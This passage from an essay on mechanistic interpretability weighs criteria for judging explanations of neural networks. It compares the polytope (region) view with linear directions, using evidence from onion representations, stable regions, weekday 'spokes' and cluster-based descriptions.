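Finally, the weights can depend on what the explanation is for. In the table below, the most important criterion for each purpose has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each.

| Purpose | Most important criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a short overview | Compression | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Reproducing ordinary behaviour | Faithfulness | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
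| Repairing the model | Interventions | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Each framework scores highest for one purpose. But if we include the printout of the model's weights, it scores 0.80 for the last two purposes, more than any of the three frameworks, although it explains nothing. This can happen because in a weighted sum, perfect scores on some criteria can make up for complete failure on another. It therefore makes sense to set minimum standards first, including one for compression, and only then weight the criteria.

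The result also depends on the scale. If we measured compression by how many times shorter a description is than the list of the model's weights, A would score 10, B about 3.3 and C about 1.7. With the same criterion weights as before, A would then beat C even for repairing the model.

The choice of weights doesn't matter if one option is best on every criterion. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that this is how scientists with different priorities can come to agree, and gives Newton's physics and its Cartesian rival as an example. Something similar happened in the dispute over group multiplication, where Wu and colleagues' account explained what both earlier teams had found and gave much better guarantees than the coset account. When criteria favor different existing explanations, looking for a new one may be more productive than arguing about weights.

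### Truth or convenience

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that the virtues are reliable indicators of truth, not just properties that scientists like. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, similarly objects that Kuhn gives the shared values no epistemological grounding, and defends norms that are reliable ways of reaching the truth. If the virtues indicate truth, their weights should depend on how reliable they are. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let researchers choose weights to suit their goals. This is sensible when deciding which explanation to use, but a researcher's goals don't affect what the network computes.

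A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's at each layer, as well as its outputs. This criterion still doesn't distinguish the explanations "adds" and "picks the larger" in the absolute-value network.

We can test whether a virtue indicates truth on systems whose workings we already know. In Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues' simulated systems, some metrics based on causal abstraction reliably detected a kind of error that description length often missed. This suggests that predicting interventions is a better sign of truth than compression. Simplicity can even mislead, as when Olah's transcoder learned a false mechanism because training rewarded it for using few units.

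When the evidence is incomplete, preferring simpler explanations can help avoid ones that fit by luck. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in its data and then predict new data badly, which is why the Akaike criterion penalises parameters. Networks don't have measurement noise, but researchers test explanations on a sample of inputs, and a complicated explanation has more ways to fit that sample by luck. Tests on new inputs and interventions check for this more directly than simplicity does. If two descriptions are both exact under every intervention, neither fits by luck, so the only reason to prefer the shorter one is that it is easier to use.

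## Regions or directions: the criteria applied

In 2022, Black and colleagues argued that directions can't fully explain a network because they leave out how it uses its nonlinearities. They proposed regions as the basic unit and called their approach the polytope lens, after the mathematical name for a shape with flat sides. Critics replied that directions could account for nonlinearities, and evidence has since accumulated on both sides.

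### The polytope lens

The boundaries between polytopes are where a neuron turns on or off. First-layer neurons have flat boundaries, while the boundaries of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a code that has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. In the absolute-value network, positive inputs have the code 10 and negative inputs 01.

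The code fixes the region's affine map. With one layer of neurons, the map's slopes are

W₂DW₁ = the sum of uᵢwᵢᵀ over the neurons that are on,

where wᵢ lists the weights into neuron i and uᵢ lists the weights out of it. Crossing one neuron's boundary adds or removes one term. If hundreds of neurons are on and none has unusually large weights, the map hardly changes, so regions whose codes differ in only a few digits should treat their inputs alike. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of neighbouring regions of this kind. The argument needs a large network, though. The absolute-value network has only two regions, and although they are neighbours, their slopes are opposite.

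Black and colleagues' main complaint about directions is that each one means what researchers think it means only over a limited range of scales, and that the directions view gives no way to find the limits. Suppose a layer's activations are (2, 1), and two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 5). Their values are 2 and 0. If we triple the activations to (6, 3), the values become 6 and 4. The direction in the first layer hasn't changed, but the second neuron has turned on, so the direction in the next layer has changed. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in an image classifier, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. They concede that the new answer is often a related category, so the direction keeps some of its meaning.

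### Three predictions

Black and colleagues first predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. They grouped similar activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and GPT-2 into clusters. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, a DNA sequence or an emotional state. Clustering the codes also worked, even though a code records only which neurons are on. One cluster of codes contained decimal points and another spans of time.

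They then looked for directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, using a form of matrix factorisation that approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts. Most of the 64 directions also had one meaning, as did most directions from InceptionV1, so the experiment supports directions about as well as regions. Single-meaning clusters are also weak evidence for regions because any reasonably smooth network treats nearby activations alike. A better test would take one mixed direction, such as the neuron for dog noses and metal poles, and check whether its meaning changes where it crosses boundaries between regions.

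The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, Black and colleagues counted the digits in which two images' codes differed and divided that number by the distance between their activations. The prediction held in the trained classifier (t = −14.7) but not in an untrained one, and the difference grew in later layers. A t statistic of this size makes chance a very unlikely explanation, even though Black and colleagues describe the difference as small.

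Finally, they predicted that boundaries would mark the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, scaling an activation up or down should change the classifier's answer where boundaries are dense. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation and the origin, which was absent in untrained networks. But when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries, so at best the boundaries mark the inner limit of a direction's range. The shell also appeared along random directions, so it isn't specific to meaningful ones.

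Black and colleagues weren't sure that the benefits of using regions outweighed the drawbacks. A direction that works everywhere is easier to use than one that works only locally, and if networks mostly use directions that work everywhere, regions add little. Clustering also puts each activation into a single category, so "dog on a beach" and "dog on a sofa" become unrelated categories. They suggested looking in the codes for patterns that could combine, as directions do.

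### Nanda's objections and Sharkey's reply

In an online discussion of the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that every ReLU network has regions, even an untrained one with random weights, so their existence isn't evidence that they are good units for explaining what a network has learned. The results on density partly answer this objection, since neither pattern appeared in untrained networks, but one effect was small and the other wasn't what the region account predicted.

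Nanda also denied that studying directions means ignoring nonlinearities. Researchers look for meaningful directions in activations that a nonlinearity has acted on, and they use circuits to explain how the nonlinearity turned the previous layer's directions into new ones. Nanda gave the analysis of modular addition as an example.

Nanda also objected that normalisation could scramble meanings stored in regions. A transformer rescales its activations to roughly a standard length whenever a layer reads them, by a factor that depends on everything the model is representing at that moment. Rescaling an activation preserves its direction but can move it into another region, so training should favour storing meanings in directions.

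Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's authors, replied that this pressure might well exist, but that a network can have both meaningful regions and meaningful directions. If every boundary passes through the origin, scaling an activation never takes it into another region, so regions amount to directions. In the example above, the second neuron turned on only because of its bias of −5. Sharkey added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere.

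Neither of them disputed the mathematics. The remaining question, an empirical one, was how much a direction's meaning varies between the regions that a trained network's activations fall in.

### Features that work as directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, grammatical number, truthfulness and the location of places, among many other features. In 2024, Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

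Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how researchers define it. In one study, a small transformer learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99 per cent of the time. A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of two features, whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from those two features alone.

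Whether a model represents a relation linearly can also depend on its training data. For pairs that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, a linear map can take a model from one to the other. For rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, researchers found no such map.

Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is too vague to be a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether they claim that the model only represents the feature linearly or also uses it. The strong form is at least testable, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformers, while accepting that many features are approximately linear over a useful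 range. Black and colleagues made a similar claim, but they wanted regions to define the range.

### When training produces a consistent direction

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study when a feature keeps the same direction in different contexts. Their example has two features, shape and colour. They subtract the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares, do the same for blue circles and squares, and take the cosine similarity α of the two differences. If α is 1, shape has the same direction in both colours.

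For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, they solve the whole course of training. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, α ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ and ν_y compare the strength of the interaction between shape and colour with the strength of shape alone, in the inputs and in the training targets. If νₓ is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.16, α is about 0.67. If the targets have no interaction, α is 1 whatever the inputs are like. With ReLU, that guarantee fails when the interaction in the inputs is stronger than shape itself. Consistent directions are therefore something that training produces under certain conditions, and we shouldn't expect them everywhere.

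Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, ReLU never makes a feature's direction more consistent and usually makes it less so. For example, suppose two neurons receive s + c and s − c, where s is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue.

| Input | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Red circle | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Blue square | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
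| Blue circle | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before ReLU, changing a circle into a square adds (2, 2) in either colour. After ReLU, it adds (2, 0) if the shape is red and (0, 2) if it is blue, so the two directions are at right angles. Nanda is still right that we can read a direction after ReLU, because the sum of the two neurons is 2 for squares and 0 for circles. But a probe trained only on red shapes would read just the first neuron and fail on blue ones.

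In practice the effect may be small. Yang and colleagues tested Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B on 18 bilingual concepts, such as the change from English to Spanish in "man" and "hombre". They removed the nonlinearity from the MLP block just before the activations they measured. The concept directions became more consistent in all 18 cases, but probe accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point on average.

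### Circles and onions

The days of the week were an early counterexample to the strong form. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found them arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months. Later experiments by Feucht and colleagues count against the claim about addition, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to do ordinary addition first. Researchers have also found numbers arranged in a spiral. But someone who thinks of features as small sets of directions can easily accept these shapes.

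Codes that depend on magnitude are harder to accommodate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored the tokens on top of one another at different scales, much as 375 combines hundreds, tens and units. No single multiplier extracts the middle digit from every three-digit number, and to find the 7 in 375 we first have to subtract 300. The researchers call these onion representations because we have to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

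They tested three hypotheses by changing the stored tokens and checking whether the network then repeated the changed sequence. The table gives the percentage of correct results by the number of values in the network's memory.

| What the intervention changes | 48 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of directions for each position | 0 | 1 | 18 | 100 |
| A set of directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 |
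| A token's vector, scaled according to its position | 83 | 89 | 91 | 94 |

The smallest network had no usable directions for individual positions, although it repeated 95 per cent of sequences correctly. This refutes the strong form for these networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, which are transformers and far larger. The large networks in this experiment did have directions, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use directions when they have enough space.

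### Regions that contain many polytopes

More recent evidence supports other kinds of regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". They moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how far the model's final activations moved. The final activations hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", they changed steadily. The researchers conclude that different meanings occupy different stable regions, within which small changes have little effect.

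Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with training and with model size, and they were nearly absent in untrained models. Nanda's objection that even random networks have regions therefore doesn't apply to stable regions. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Stable regions seem to be much larger than polytopes. The path between two prompts usually had one jump, while hundreds or thousands of units in the model's MLP blocks changed sign. Janiak and colleagues compared only the two ends of each path, so we don't know how many units changed sign along the flat stretches and how many at the jump.

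Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found something similar in the circle of weekdays. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved an activation around the curve at layer 2 and measured the effect on later activations and the model's output. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. The zones of low sensitivity around each day also extended outwards from the circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

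If the circle were continuous, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, perhaps a time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Changing the time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as changing the time did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text, activations clustered around the seven days, with empty space between them.

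The day of the week behaves like a choice between seven regions, while the time of day behaves more like a direction. However, steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a much smoother response. The steps were also partly due to the model's scores for the words "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, although a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those words.

### Clusters with their own directions

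Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations with regions and directions together. They divide a model's activations into up to 32,000 overlapping clusters and give each cluster a centre μ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix W. They write an activation x in cluster k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where z gives its position within the cluster. Here again, the clusters are statistical groupings and don't follow the on/off boundaries of neurons. One cluster in Llama 3.1 8B covers film and book genres, and its directions separate fantasy from television comedy and spy stories.

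Shafran and colleagues tested the clusters on the MIB benchmark's swapping tasks. The scores below are comparable only with one another, because the scores given earlier for the same tasks are averages over layers.

| Units swapped | Continent, Gemma 2 2B | Continent, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters and their directions | 85.7 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
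| Sparse autoencoder directions | 71.7 | 70.6 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Individual neurons | 69.7 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 75.0 |
| Directions trained for the task | 84.2 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 91.7 |

The clusters beat the autoencoders on every task shown. This may be partly because the researchers fitted the clusters to the benchmark's own training examples, while the autoencoders were general-purpose. In Gemma, using only the cluster centres left the continent score at 86 but cut the answer-position score from 80 to 39. The continent therefore seems to depend on which cluster a city is in, while the answer's position seems to depend on where the activation lies within its cluster.

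They also judged how much of each description was interpretable, weighting each part by its size. The average was 96 per cent for clusters and 29 per cent for autoencoders. The comparison is rough because it used only 50 activations for each method, the judging procedures differed, and a cluster description has only two parts, whereas an autoencoder's usually has dozens.

### Directions among regions

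In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) combine the two frameworks differently. They summarise each region's affine map by adding up the slopes of all the outputs with respect to each input, and call the resulting list of sums a centroid. They hypothesise that features are directions among centroids.

The ten-input network fits this idea well. It has one output, so a region's centroid is its list of ten slopes, each +1 or −1. The centroids of the 1,024 regions are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, and ten directions, such as "x₃ is negative", describe them all. Walker and colleagues' proposal keeps the regions and adds the kind of combinable features that clustering lacked.

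Centroids may also help to separate features that a network uses from those that are only present in its activations. Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothes in ten colours, varied how strongly colour correlated with the type of clothing, and trained networks to classify the pictures. A probe could read the colour from the networks' activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant.

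However, the summary can lose information. In a network with two outputs, |x| and −|x|, the two slopes cancel in each region, so both centroids are 0 even though each output's slope has opposite signs in the two regions.

### Compression

The weights determine the full list of polytopes, as in the ten-input network, so it is more useful to compare learned directions with larger regions such as clusters. The result of that comparison depends on whether features combine.

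Ten independent yes-or-no features need ten directions but 1,024 clusters, so directions have a clear advantage here. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features represented this way can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the network must be able to read each feature linearly.

The days of the week don't combine, since a date falls on only one of them. Naming one of seven clusters or directions takes 2.8 bits, but a direction also needs a strength, which at 7 bits brings its total to almost 10. If moving along a direction makes little difference, those 7 bits are mostly wasted.

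Shafran and colleagues' mixed description can exploit both kinds of structure, but its dictionary is large. With 8,000 clusters, each with a centre and ten directions, we must specify 88,000 vectors before describing any activation. To choose by description length, we would have to compare it with an autoencoder at equal error and count both dictionaries. Parameter decomposition, a third candidate, splits the weights, so its basic units need not be regions or directions of activation space.

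### Predicted interventions

The two frameworks give the same predictions for a small enough change, because a ReLU network is exactly linear within a polytope, but their predictions differ for large changes. If a direction has the same effect everywhere, doubling a change should double its effect. Janiak and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues found flat stretches and jumps instead, so predicting the effect of a large change requires knowing where the boundaries are. For the Othello or Golden Gate Bridge features, a direction may be enough over the range that matters.

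To test control, Shafran and colleagues steered models by moving activations towards a cluster's centre. Compared with autoencoder directions, this roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and improved it by about a third in Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. But directions trained with labelled examples did better still, as did prompting. On the benchmark above, trained directions also matched the clusters on continents and beat them on answer positions. So directions that work well exist, even where the unsupervised methods fail to find them.

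### Causal abstraction with restricted maps

Polytopes can describe a ReLU network exactly without showing which algorithm the network follows. To identify the algorithm, researchers need an alignment map. The usual response to the non-linear representation dilemma is to require that map to be linear, which favours directions from the start. In Csordás and colleagues' smallest networks, a linear map would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the network didn't store the tokens by position.

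Researchers could allow a different linear map in each region. This is a modest extension with a handful of regions, but with one region per hidden state it becomes the lookup table that makes any algorithm fit. The regions therefore have to be few, and researchers should fix them before choosing which algorithm to look for, using either the network's own boundaries or clusters fitted without reference to the task.

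The onion map is a good example of a restricted nonlinear map. It has one vector for each token and a simple rule for how the scale depends on position, so it has little room to memorise the answers to swaps. Checking such a map against a network with random weights would still be worthwhile, because a simple map can also create parasite features.

### Proportionality

An exact polytope is usually too detailed to be a proportional cause, because it specifies the state of every neuron, and most single neurons make little difference to the next word. A direction without a region can be too vague. In the two-neuron example, changing (h₁, h₂) by (2, 0) turns a red circle into a square, but we can't infer from this how the same change affects blue shapes.

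Stable regions and spokes come closer to being proportional. For predicting what Llama will do with a weekday, which spoke the activation is on matters much more than how far along the spoke it lies. The same seven regions leave out the information needed to predict the hour, which a direction off the circle captures. The proportional unit can therefore differ between two effects of the same activation.

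### Where they are rivals

Polytopes and directions are often compatible descriptions of the same network at different levels. Black and colleagues say that the two views are identical within a polytope. A circuit can describe how directions in one layer produce directions in the next, and the polytopes then specify exactly which neurons carry out that computation.

Regions and directions become rival frameworks when one side claims that a direction has the same meaning everywhere and the other claims that its meaning depends on the region. The evidence is against both claims in their general form. Many directions work across most of the tested activations, but weekdays and onion codes need more than single directions. The most defensible position is to start with directions, add regions where a direction's effect changes, and use regions much larger than polytopes unless single neurons turn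 out to matter.

A fairly simple experiment could decide individual cases. Researchers could find a direction using activations from one region, add the same vector to activations in other regions, and compare the effects. The direction is enough if the effects match, but the explanation needs regions if the effects differ in ways the region predicts. To choose between polytopes and larger regions, researchers could repeat this with activations that lie in the same stable region but have different codes. The extra detail of polytopes would be justified only if the codes predicted further differences.

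Whether an explanation needs regions or only directions can vary from layer to layer. An explanation of the absolute-value network in terms of its input needs two regions. But adding 1 to h₁ in the hidden layer raises the output by 1 in every state, so a direction is enough there.
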